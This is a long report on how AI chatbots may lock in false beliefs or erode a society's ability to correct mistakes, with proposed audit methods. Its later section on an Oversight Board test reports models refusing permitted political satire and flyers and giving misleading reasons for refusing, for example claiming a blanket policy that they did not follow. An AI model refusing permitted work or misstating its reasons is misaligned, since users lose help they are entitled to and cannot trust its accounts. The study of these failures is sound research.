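A score of 1 means that every pair of concepts meets only at the root of the tree, and 0 means that all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if every pair meets in a group of 1,000. If 1% of pairs in that tree were identical and the rest met only at the root, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.33, so any repeated automated messages that the filter missed could lower the score a lot.

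Over the whole year, Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups. The researchers doubt that the gap on value-laden concepts arose because people moved different kinds of work to different models.

They then checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would suggest that the update caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates they could test. But for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, the result was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and on one of the others diversity rose.

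A third test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for the date, the user's language and other differences. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure, based on data from 181 users, was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and admit they do not know why diversity dropped. Other things that changed over time could explain it, and OpenAI may not have trained on these particular conversations. They want randomised experiments. AI companies could run these on their own users, and outsiders could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

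A new version also differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to users' beliefs. If it were better at writing code, people might bring it a narrower range of tasks. The measure also covers what people write about rather than what they believe, and two users who both ask about abortion could hold opposite views. The WildChat results are a good reason to run the experiment, but they are weak evidence that anyone's belief has locked in.

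### How realistic are the assumptions?

With a billion users and trust values of 0.1 in both directions, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ would be about 10 million, far above the threshold. But people usually trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If training roughly averages users' views instead of adding them up, λ₁ is about 1/(N − 1), and the product is about λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the chatbot's belief more than their own. There seem to be no good estimates of λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot.

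The model also leaves out conversations between users. Adding them would make lock-in more likely, because each new link gives participants another way to count the same evidence twice.

In the equations, users lock in even though they take new measurements in every round, because they don't account for where the chatbot's confidence came from. A real beekeeper who reads about the college's trial would probably give it more than 1% of the weight, especially if the chatbot could cite no trial of its own. An experiment could measure how fresh evidence affects the loop with real users, which the simulation left out.

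Training on problems that a program can check gives a chatbot evidence that doesn't come from users. In the equations, this moves the threshold only if developers then rely less on users' opinions, which lowers λ₁. Such a shift seems plausible in mathematics but less likely in a field like beekeeping.

Lock-in also requires trust to stay high. The proof still holds if trust differs between users and changes slowly, provided the combined effect stays above the threshold. But if both trust values fell from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 rounds, then by the same equations real evidence would outweigh the accumulated repetition about 65 rounds later. Users or developers can therefore undo lock-in by becoming somewhat more sceptical.

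### When cheap answers crowd out rare knowledge

People can also lose access to a correct minority view without becoming overconfident. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens when AI makes common knowledge easier to get than rare knowledge. The model represents all true knowledge as a bell curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, which is like reading a book, or pay less for an AI sample, which is like reading a summary. By default, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two-fifths of the curve.

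The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to look for neglected ideas. But they learn only gradually what each source is worth. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 when the AI sample cost the same as the full one, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half price.

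These figures also depend on the assumption that, every ten rounds, a new generation takes current public knowledge to be the whole range of knowledge, and the AI's limits shrink with it. Without this assumption, the tails get thinner but the problem does not keep getting worse. An AI that omitted only ideas more than two standard deviations from the mean did little harm, and people who quickly learned the value of rare samples avoided much of the damage.

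The settings are invented, so the figures are not a forecast. But the assumption about newcomers fits the history of ulcers well, because clinicians took for granted that someone would already have described any bacteria in the stomach.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines why people might stop producing new knowledge. In its model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. If AI gives them good personal advice, they make less effort, and shared knowledge can shrink. Ines, for instance, might get her answer from a chatbot and never post about her nine hives.

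*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this collapse is only one possible outcome. It depends on how much less effort people make, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25%, which is some evidence that people are making less effort, but those who stop posting there may still be learning and sharing elsewhere.

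### AI contagion in social networks

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add conversation between people, which the lock-in model leaves out. They track the average error in what people believe, e, and the error in what AI produces, q. From one round to the next,

new e = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)αe + μ(1 − κ)q]

new q = γq + (1 − γ)e.

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, α is how much sharing amplifies errors, and δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget. A filter removes a share κ of AI errors before they reach anyone. When developers retrain the AI, γ is the weight they give to its previous data and 1 − γ is the weight on what people now say. Errors die out if

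(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

Bos and Bosi conclude that regulators should require stronger filters as AI spreads, and that users' own checking helps but is generally not enough. They also argue for focusing on the most influential platforms, because errors that start there have the most effect.

Their formula supports the warning about AI less than it first appears to. If errors die out in a society without AI, then α(1 − δ) is less than 1, and the left side of the condition is below 1 for any amount of AI, even without a filter. So in these equations, AI can make errors last longer but cannot start a runaway loop in a society that was stable before. Suppose α is 0.8 and people catch 10% of errors. Without AI, the average error shrinks by 28% a round. If 30% of information comes from an unfiltered AI and γ is 0.5, the average error eventually shrinks by about 13% a round. This slower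 correction could still do a lot of harm if the error concerns a medicine.

The older training data in this model carry the AI's previous errors, and their share, γ, doesn't appear in the condition. An archive of accurate text from outside the loop would still help, because the AI could learn from text that its own errors had not affected.

### Do models collapse when they train on their own output?

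Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train models on text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. In one of their examples, which Peterson reproduces, a small model continued a passage about medieval church towers. After nine generations of training on earlier models' output, it produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

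Rare material disappears first because of chance. Suppose one page in 100 contains an argument against autumn syrup, and each new model learns only from 100 pages that the previous model wrote. There is about a 37% chance that none of those 100 pages contains the argument. If none does, no later model can learn it. Real training sets are much larger, but an unusual observation may still appear in them only a few times.

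The main evidence against inevitable collapse comes from experiments that keep the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. Adding is usually the more realistic case, because developers can keep older text. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites work in which one or more rounds of training a model on its own output improved it, though repeated rounds made it narrower.

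Hodel and West found that using several models also slows the decline. Wright and colleagues found that the newer chatbots they tested mostly gave a wider range of claims than older ones, which is evidence against a collapse already under way. For now, total collapse looks avoidable. Losing a few rare but correct claims is more plausible, and standard quality tests could easily miss it.

Chatbots that search the web can create a faster loop, because they can find their own earlier answers without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds in simulations that answers become much less varied when a model retrieves documents it wrote.

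### Ways to break the loop

| Model | What could break the loop | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Lower trust on either side, such as by giving less weight to opinions that AI has influenced | No published test |
| Knowledge collapse | Rewards for rare knowledge, AI answers that cover a wider range, and less AI built on other AI's output | In Peterson's simulations |
| AI contagion | Filters on AI output and more checking by users | In theory only |
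| Model collapse | Keeping original data and adding new human text | In laboratory experiments, mostly with small models |

Most of these remedies would be easier if developers could tell where text came from. Since 2024, Google has used SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini models with a slight statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. But heavy rewriting weakens the watermark, and it covers only models whose developers use it.

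Even perfect labels for AI-written text would miss some of the models' influence. *RAG Collapse* describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article unaided. A detector would correctly identify a human author, even though the list came from ChatGPT. *The social consequences of AI delegation* similarly argues that commissioning new human text can keep AI writing out of training data but cannot restore the writers' independence.

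Developers should therefore record the evidence for a claim as well as its author. If 1,000 posts recommend syrup and all rely on the handbook, a chatbot should treat them as one source. If the college's trial then finds that unfed hives do better, the chatbot should count that trial once too, however many people repeat the result. This would stop repetition from adding to a model's confidence, but tracing claims to their evidence would be slow, and often impossible for casual posts.

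As a cheaper step, the developer could ask a random sample of users for their views before they see the AI's answer, then train one version of a model on those views and another on what users said afterwards. If the second version became more confident without becoming more accurate, the developer would have direct evidence of double counting.

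## Detecting a loss of correction early

Agreement grows both when a society is learning and when a feedback loop entrenches a false belief. Radomski and colleagues found that only four of 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Fifty years later, hardly any papers disputed that bacteria cause most ulcers. A count of dissenting papers would have been close to zero both times, even though researchers had dropped the bacterial explanation without a proper test in the earlier period and had tested it before accepting it in the later one.

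A society that stops noticing its mistakes is unlikely to notice this change. An auditor can partly overcome this problem without knowing which current beliefs are false. The auditor can submit claims whose evidence they control, review old disputes that now have an answer, and track how long challenges wait to be tested. These methods measure the steps of correction rather than the amount of agreement.

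| Step | Indicator | Data source | How it can mislead | Second indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts | Share of open questions on which chatbots mention the contrary evidence | A fixed list of questions, asked every month | Chatbots may add an objection to everything | Share of people who can name an objection to something they believe |
| Says so | Gap between private and public dissent | Yearly survey | People miscount or misread the questions | Ratio of anonymous to signed reports at safety offices |
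| Reaches a person able to judge | Pass rate of planted claims | Platforms, journals and chatbots | Staff or software may recognise the plants | Recheck rates for real removals and rejections |
| Has the claim tested | Share of credible challenges that get a direct test within five years | A public register of challenges | Tests may be too small to find anything | Share of tests large enough to detect a useful difference |
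| Sees the result adopted | Time from a test result to new guidelines, practice and chatbot answers | Guideline archives, prescriptions, monthly questions | Errors that nobody corrects never enter the average | Share of a sample of refuted practices still in use |

Diversity scores are less useful as early warnings. Hill-Shannon diversity in chatbots' answers and lineage diversity in users' messages can both fall because people have learned something, and neither measures whether claims are true.

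### Planted claims

To plant a claim, an auditor writes two reports with the same methods, sample size and strength of result, one supporting the accepted view and the other contradicting it. On the beekeepers' forum, one post might report that 19 of 20 fed hives survived the winter, compared with 14 of 20 unfed ones, and the other would swap the numbers. The auditor submits both and records which get through. A post could count as getting through if it reaches at least one person able to judge the claim, and a journal submission if it goes out to reviewers.

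Mahoney's 1977 experiment on reviewers worked this way. In 2000 Edzard Ernst, Karl Resch and John Garrow ran a similar one on 398 reviewers. They wrote two versions of a sound but fictitious obesity trial, one with a conventional treatment and one with an unconventional treatment, and assessed the reviewers covertly, as Times Higher Education describes. Reviewers slightly favoured the conventional version. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Green objected that Ernst had not considered whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically valid for obesity. The objection is fair, so the auditor should ask reviewers to judge the methods separately from the conclusion.

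An auditor can measure how a language model weighs evidence separately from what it already believed. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was, then showed them experimental results one at a time and asked again after each. The change in the log odds is the weight the model gave to that result. A result that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should double the odds, moving a claim that starts at 50% to 67% and an unpopular one that starts at 10% to 18%. A model that moves the unpopular claim only to 12% has given the result less than a third of the weight it should have.

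Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could usually rank supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, but their stated probabilities were not significantly better than answering 50% every time. Models also tended to overreact to new results. An auditor should therefore compare the weights a model gives to the two twins in each pair, rather than compare either weight with a perfect reasoner's.

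The number of claims determines how small a loss the audit can find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims in each period. For a fall from 80% to 70%, that is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,090, while a fall to 60% would take only about 80.

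A platform that became stricter with everybody would also show this fall, so the auditor needs the orthodox twins for comparison. A loss of correction should widen the gap between the twins' pass rates. The sample has to be larger because four pass rates now add noise instead of two. If the orthodox claims pass 90% of the time in both periods, detecting the same ten-point loss takes about 430 pairs per period. Those pairs also have to cover different topics. If the auditor made 430 pairs by rewording each of 43 claims ten ways, and results for rewordings of the same claim had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would give only as much information as about 78 independent pairs.

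No journal would put up with 860 fake papers a year.

*The present and future of peer review* notes that informed consent is hard to get for experiments on peer review, that people may behave differently when they know about an experiment, and that some scientific circles resist auditing. A group of journals could instead agree in advance to each receive a few planted papers at unannounced times. The auditor would withdraw every planted paper before publication and tell the reviewers afterwards.

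Planted claims are much better suited to testing software. A platform can cheaply run 430 pairs through a copy of its moderation and ranking systems, without deceiving anyone or exposing the public to a false claim about vaccines. The auditor should write new pairs each year and keep them secret, or developers may tune their systems to pass.

### Backtests with vintage models

Planted claims can show that a system rejects challenges, but not whether it rejects those that would have proved right. To test that, an auditor needs old disputes whose outcomes are not in the AI's training data. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Owain Evans proposed such models in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, partly to test whether AI could forecast later events or reinvent later ideas, and partly to measure how surprising those ideas were.

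For collective error correction, the backtest would compare unpopular ideas that later evidence vindicated with unpopular ideas that it refuted. With a cutoff at the end of 1930, the first group could include continental drift and the second "mitogenetic rays". The Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch claimed in 1923 that dividing cells emit faint ultraviolet rays that make nearby cells divide, but careful tests in the 1930s failed to find the effect. The auditor should pick ideas from journals of the time before looking up what became of them, because histories of science overrepresent unpopular ideas that turned out to be right.

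The score could be the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen vindicated idea above a randomly chosen refuted one. A score of 50% would mean the model can't tell them apart, which may be no worse than experts managed at the time. A score well below 50% would be alarming, because the model would tend to rate vindicated ideas below refuted ones. With 30 ideas in each group, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The auditor should also record how many ideas in each group the model rates as worth testing, since a society can correct its mistakes by testing ideas, without predicting which will be vindicated.

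Telling a modern chatbot to forget everything after a given date would be cheaper, but it doesn't work well enough. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that such instructions worked for about 82.5% of direct factual questions but only 19.2% of questions that later events affected indirectly. For example, a model told to forget everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, not 2021, because it shouldn't know about Covid. Models that reason before answering did better, at roughly 50–70%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the instructions by having models restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, but the best prompts still failed on 29–41% of the indirect questions, depending on the model. If a chatbot told to answer as of 1975 uses even a little of its knowledge that antibiotics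 cure ulcers, it can seem open-minded about whether bacteria cause them.

### What current vintage models can do

The best-known vintage model is Talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. On basic language and arithmetic, it does about as well as a model of the same design trained on the modern web. It does worse on tests of knowledge, even when questions that would make no sense in 1930 are removed. Given examples, it can write some one-line computer programs. TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) is about half Talkie's size and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. The training text of a smaller model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before Einstein's theory of special relativity.

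Luo and colleagues asked these and other models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate detail.

| Model | Correct, events before the cutoff | Correct, events after the cutoff | Same, ignoring the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (chat version) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% before, 0.9% after |
| TypewriterLM (best version for recall) | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% before, 0.6% after |

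The leakage may be larger than it looks, because a model that recalls little will also reveal little of what leaked. TypewriterLM recalls 0.6% of later events and 20.3% of earlier ones. If it recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones, these figures suggest that about 3% of the later events got into its training text. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and that the current version has picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

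Leaks happen because old texts are hard to date. Luo and colleagues traced mentions of Czechoslovakia's founding in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to serials that the library had filed under the year each series began. For the Chinese model *Lüshi-1840* (2026), researchers initially dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. The resulting collection was mostly from before 1644 but contained scattered later text, so they had to date the books again. One leaked textbook could ruin a backtest on continental drift while barely changing a general leakage score, so the auditor should search the training text for each idea on the list.

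In a backtest, the auditor should also read the probabilities the model assigns to answers rather than ask it for an essay. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that Talkie led the open models they compared at giving high probabilities to authentic answers from the period, but that commercial models were better at writing such answers. Even then, the result describes only the model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that talking to a vintage model cannot establish what people in its period believed, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) cites evidence that language models under-represent minority opinions.

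### Nobody seems to have run the backtest

No published test seems to compare how a vintage model treats unpopular ideas that later evidence vindicated with how it treats ones that later evidence refuted. The nearest is *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026), which trained a very small model on general English text without astronomy, then on works of astronomy from before Copernicus, to see whether the idea that the Earth moves would still appear. The idea appeared in 5.7% of the model's continuations, down from 8.3% before the astronomy training, and almost all the text was only partly coherent. This is not evidence that the model could assess the idea.

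Another backtest, *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), had AI propose theories from what researchers knew in June 2025 and checked them against papers from the next six months. Among theories meant to be novel, 61% of the checkable predictions held up when the AI had read the literature, compared with 34% when it worked from memory. But only 16% of the laws proposed from the literature and 4% of those proposed from memory had any relevant new papers, and six months is too short to test most unpopular ideas. *ProgressGym* (2024) includes 18 models trained on text from different centuries to study how moral values change and how AI might lock them in. It could be a starting point for a backtest on moral questions such as slavery.

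An auditor could begin with newer disputes, using an open model from 2023 as the vintage model. It has a recent cutoff and is far more capable than Talkie. Regulators could also ask this year's chatbots about 200 live disputes, store the answers, and score them in five years. That would eliminate leakage, but any warning would come late.

### Time from challenge to correction

The measured time from the first credible challenge to a correction depends heavily on which event counts as the first challenge. For ulcers, the American recommendation of antibiotics came ten years after the 1984 paper, but 54 years after Freedberg and Barron observed bacteria. A workable rule is to start counting when someone publishes an observation that others could check, and to stop when a fair test settles the question and the relevant authority acts on the result. A challenge that fails its test also counts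 as settled, because the process has worked.

The average time to answer a challenge misleads here because it includes only challenges that get an answer. Suppose people raise 100 credible challenges in one decade, and 60 get an answer after an average of four years. In the next decade, only 20 of 100 get an answer, after an average of two years. The average time has halved, but the share answered has fallen by two-thirds. The auditor should therefore report the share answered within a fixed period, such as five years, once every challenge in the group is at least that old.

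Retractions are the easiest corrections to assign a date to. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism in 1998. The journalist Brian Deer reported serious problems with it in 2004, and the journal retracted it six years later. Retractions mostly concern faulty papers, though, and many people can share a mistake that is based on honest research.

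Reversals of medical guidelines are a more direct measure of whether a society corrects its mistakes. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading medical journals and found 396 established practices that later trials had contradicted. An auditor could look up when each country changed its guidelines and how long doctors kept using the old treatment. An agency that changed its advice after every new paper would score well on speed alone, so the auditor should also count how many of its reversals the agency later undoes.

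Tracking whether chatbots correct their answers takes little effort. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered confidently without properly accounting for later corrections or retractions, but one example can't show how common this is. An auditor could keep a list of 200 recent retractions and reversals, ask the main chatbots about each one every month, and record when the answer changes. Asking with web search both on and off would be useful, because a chatbot may find the correction online while the underlying model still gives the old answer.

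### Private and public opinion

People may have doubts that they don't express. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

He argues that each person speaks out only once enough others have. Suppose ten beekeepers all privately doubt the syrup. Ines will speak regardless. Two others will speak once two people have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten people respectively. At first, only Ines speaks. If one of the beekeepers who needed two people now needs only one, that beekeeper joins her, which is enough for the next to speak, and so on until nine of the ten are speaking. Public dissent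 has gone from one person to nine with almost no change in private opinion, so the number of people speaking out beforehand gives almost no warning of the shift.

A list experiment estimates how many people privately hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The others see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The association is wrong about syrup." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, the gap between private and stated opinion is 25 points.

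The method needs large samples because the answers to the harmless statements add noise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, 1,000 people in each half give a margin of error of about nine points. Detecting a ten-point change between two surveys requires about 3,100 people in each half of each survey. The longer list can also lower people's counts for reasons unrelated to fear. In 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, a little lower than in direct questions, but they warned that the method itself might account for part of the gap. To check for this effect, the auditor should include a statement that nobody would hide agreeing with and see whether it also shows a gap.

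A shrinking gap may mean that people have become free to speak, but it may also mean that they have stopped doubting because they no longer hear the contrary evidence. The indicator for the first step should help to tell these apart.

### Critical slowing down and the disruption index

Some researchers hope to find general warning signs that work for lakes, climates and societies alike. The best known is critical slowing down. Near a tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so its ups and downs become larger and each measurement resembles the last one more. In the simplest model,

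next value = a × current value + noise,

the correlation between successive measurements is a. When a is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in one period. When it is 0.9, that takes between six and seven.

A rising correlation between successive measurements of opinion is a poor alarm for a loss of correction, because it warns that a system is about to leave a stable state, whereas lock-in makes a belief too stable. In a locked-in society, opinion would return quickly to the consensus after each challenge, so the correlation would stay low and signal no problem. It might warn of a sudden shift like those Kuran described, but that would take far more data than most surveys provide. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with 80% power takes about 250 monthly measurements, or about 20 years of data, on each side of the change.

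The disruption index is meant to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. It counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references (A), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only its references (C):

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

If A is 6, B is 2 and C is 12, the index is 0.2. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average disruption across 45 million papers had fallen sharply since 1945. This looked like evidence that science was losing its ability to overturn ideas.

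Critics have since given two reasons to doubt it. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that the index falls as papers cite more sources, because C grows. If C rises from 12 to 32 in the example, the index halves, though nothing about the paper has changed. Vincent Holst and colleagues found that many older papers appear in the databases without references, which gives them the maximum score of 1. Park and colleagues have defended their result. Even if they are right, the index doesn't belong on a dashboard, because a trial showing that a common treatment doesn't work could correct a serious mistake and still score close to zero.

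### A dashboard for an invented country

Suppose Velland, a country of ten million people, starts measuring all five steps every year. An office there sets each alarm level so that random variation alone would trigger the alarm in about 2.5% of years.

| Step | Indicator (yearly sample) | Baseline | Alarm level | This year | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts | Open questions on which chatbots mention contrary evidence (300) | 62% | Below 54% | 60% | Tests have settled some of the questions |
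| Says so | Gap between private and public dissent (6,200 people) | 10 points | Above 17 | 12 | New survey wording |
| Reaches a person able to judge | Gap in pass rates between planted twins (430 pairs) | 10 points | Above 17 | 19 | Badly matched twins |
| Has the claim tested | Challenges tested within five years (120) | 45% | Below 32% | 41% | More challenges that need slow or costly tests |
| Sees the result adopted | Results in guidelines within two years (60) | 50% | Below 32% | 48% | Authorities update guidelines on a fixed schedule |

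*All figures are invented.*

With five indicators, at least one would cross its alarm level by chance in about 12% of years. When one does cross, Velland therefore checks the second indicator for that step and raises a public alarm only if both have moved. If the two are independent and equally strict, false alarms fall to about 0.3% of years. However, a loss that each indicator would detect 80% of the time then sets off the alarm in only 64% of years, though the chance of catching it within two years is about 87%.

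With only 60 results a year, adoption could fall from 50% to 35% without crossing the office's alarm level. The baseline may also be bad already, and a country that lost the ability to correct itself ten years ago would show no change today. Velland should compare its figures with other countries' and ask foreign specialists to choose some of the challenges on its register, since its own experts may share the mistakes it needs to find.

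The office should write down which causes of an alarm would count as harmless before it sees the figures. Otherwise, officials will be able to explain away any alarm. A cause is harmless if the dissenters' claims have been tested fairly and failed, if the measurement changed but the system did not, or if orthodox claims fare just as badly.

This year the gap between the planted twins' pass rates grew from 10 points in the baseline year to 19, which is past its alarm level. The pass rate for heterodox claims fell from 80% to 70%, while the rate for orthodox claims only slipped from 90% to 89%, so the platforms have not become stricter with everyone. Outside specialists rate the methods in both sets of twins equally, which rules out bad matching. In a random recheck of 2,000 real removals, the second indicator, 9% were mistakes, up from 5%. Most of the fall in the heterodox pass rate comes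 from one large platform that replaced its moderation model in March. When the office runs the same 430 pairs through an archived copy of the old model, the gap returns to 10 points, which is strong evidence that the new model caused the loss.

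## Who can change the system once a warning comes

Velland's office knows that one platform's new moderation model caused the loss, but it doesn't run the platform. The platform's managers chose the model, and replacing it would mean admitting a mistake. If the government ran the platform, the model might be doing what ministers wanted. Political theorists have studied how to correct powerful people who don't want to change course, and three of them are useful here.

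### Popper, Anderson and Hirschman

In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence", rather than who should rule, as they had since Plato. His answer was a majority vote, because he thought nobody had found a better way to dismiss a government, though he did not think majorities were usually right. In an article for Der Spiegel (1987), he recognised only two forms of state, distinguished by whether people can remove the government without bloodshed.

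Applied to AI, Popper's test is whether the people harmed by a mediator's mistakes can replace it, or the people in charge of it, without too much hardship. Arguing over whether companies, governments or scientists should control AI returns to the question he rejected, which was who should rule. A company's owners can dismiss its managers, but they may lose nothing when a correct warning disappears. If a government runs the mediator, voters can dismiss that government, but they may depend on the mediator itself to find out how well it works.

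Passing Popper's test doesn't guarantee a better replacement. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the question of what happens if voters remove the people who believe in democracy. Similarly, users could abandon an accurate chatbot for one that flatters them. The test also does little for a minority with unorthodox views, which cannot win a vote until it persuades the majority.

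*The Epistemology of Democracy*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, helps with that second problem. It compares three models of how democracies learn. The first is Condorcet's jury theorem. The second is Lu Hong and Scott Page's Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem, which shows that under certain conditions a random group of varied problem-solvers does better than a group of the best ones, who tend to get stuck in the same places. The third is the philosopher John Dewey's, which treats policies as experiments that citizens should revise when they see the results.

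Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it accounts for the variety of people who take part, how discussion and voting affect each other, and feedback through elections and protests. One of her examples is community forestry in India and Nepal, where men made rules that closed forests to firewood collectors. Most of the collectors were women, and the groups had left them out although they knew most about what the rules would do.

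A company that relies on users' ratings follows Condorcet, and one that hires varied testers before a launch follows Hong and Page. Under Dewey's model, the company must also collect reports of failure after the launch and act on them. Dewey's model seems the best guide of the three, but it depends on people noticing the harm. Ines cannot complain about a demotion she never discovers, so an operator also needs planted claims and random rechecks.

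In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave or stay and complain. Leaving can weaken complaint, because those who care most about quality often go first. Suppose 1,000 beekeepers pay for a chatbot and 40 of them know enough to spot its mistakes. If 30 of those 40 switch to a rival, the company loses 3% of its customers but three-quarters of those who could tell it what is wrong. Hirschman also noted that rival firms with the same fault can keep exchanging dissatisfied customers without any firm improving.

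Critics have objected that Hirschman gave no formal account of how an organisation's response depends on how hard it is to leave or complain. He later found that leaving and complaining can reinforce each other, as in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration encouraged protests at home.

| | Company | Elected government | Government that voters can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Owners can replace managers but may have no reason to | Voters can, if they learn of the fault | Only insiders can |
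| Feedback | The company holds most of the evidence | Elections, courts, protests and the press | Complaining is dangerous, so officials hear little |
| Leaving | Easy, but useful only if rivals make different mistakes | Hard for an official service | Emigration, or foreign tools the state may block |

### A test of ten models on political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether AI models reflect governments' limits on speech. In March 2026, the Board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board repeated each request five times and got 13,524 usable responses.

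The models refused 34% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4, at 59% and 16%, and for Llama 4 Maverick, at 30% and 0%. But Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, so a company can build a capable model without this gap.

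The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president because, it said, it would not target any political figure in any country, but it wrote one against Donald Trump all five times.

The study can't show that the laws caused the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. That pattern fits better with a model avoiding subjects its training text treats as sensitive than with one following local law. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might struggle to get help with a flyer about China, but the flyer request it tested placed the protest in the country being criticized. Refusing could therefore have been a reasonable precaution to protect a user in Riyadh, for example. Most models refused less often when asked for a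 limerick, a request that mentioned no protest.

The results need checking before anyone uses them to choose a product. The study's table on Taiwan seems to attach several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI figures to the wrong models, because the figures match the rest of the report only if the model names are swapped. The Board also oversees Meta, which made one of the ten models, though it criticized that model too.

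### State media in the training text

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

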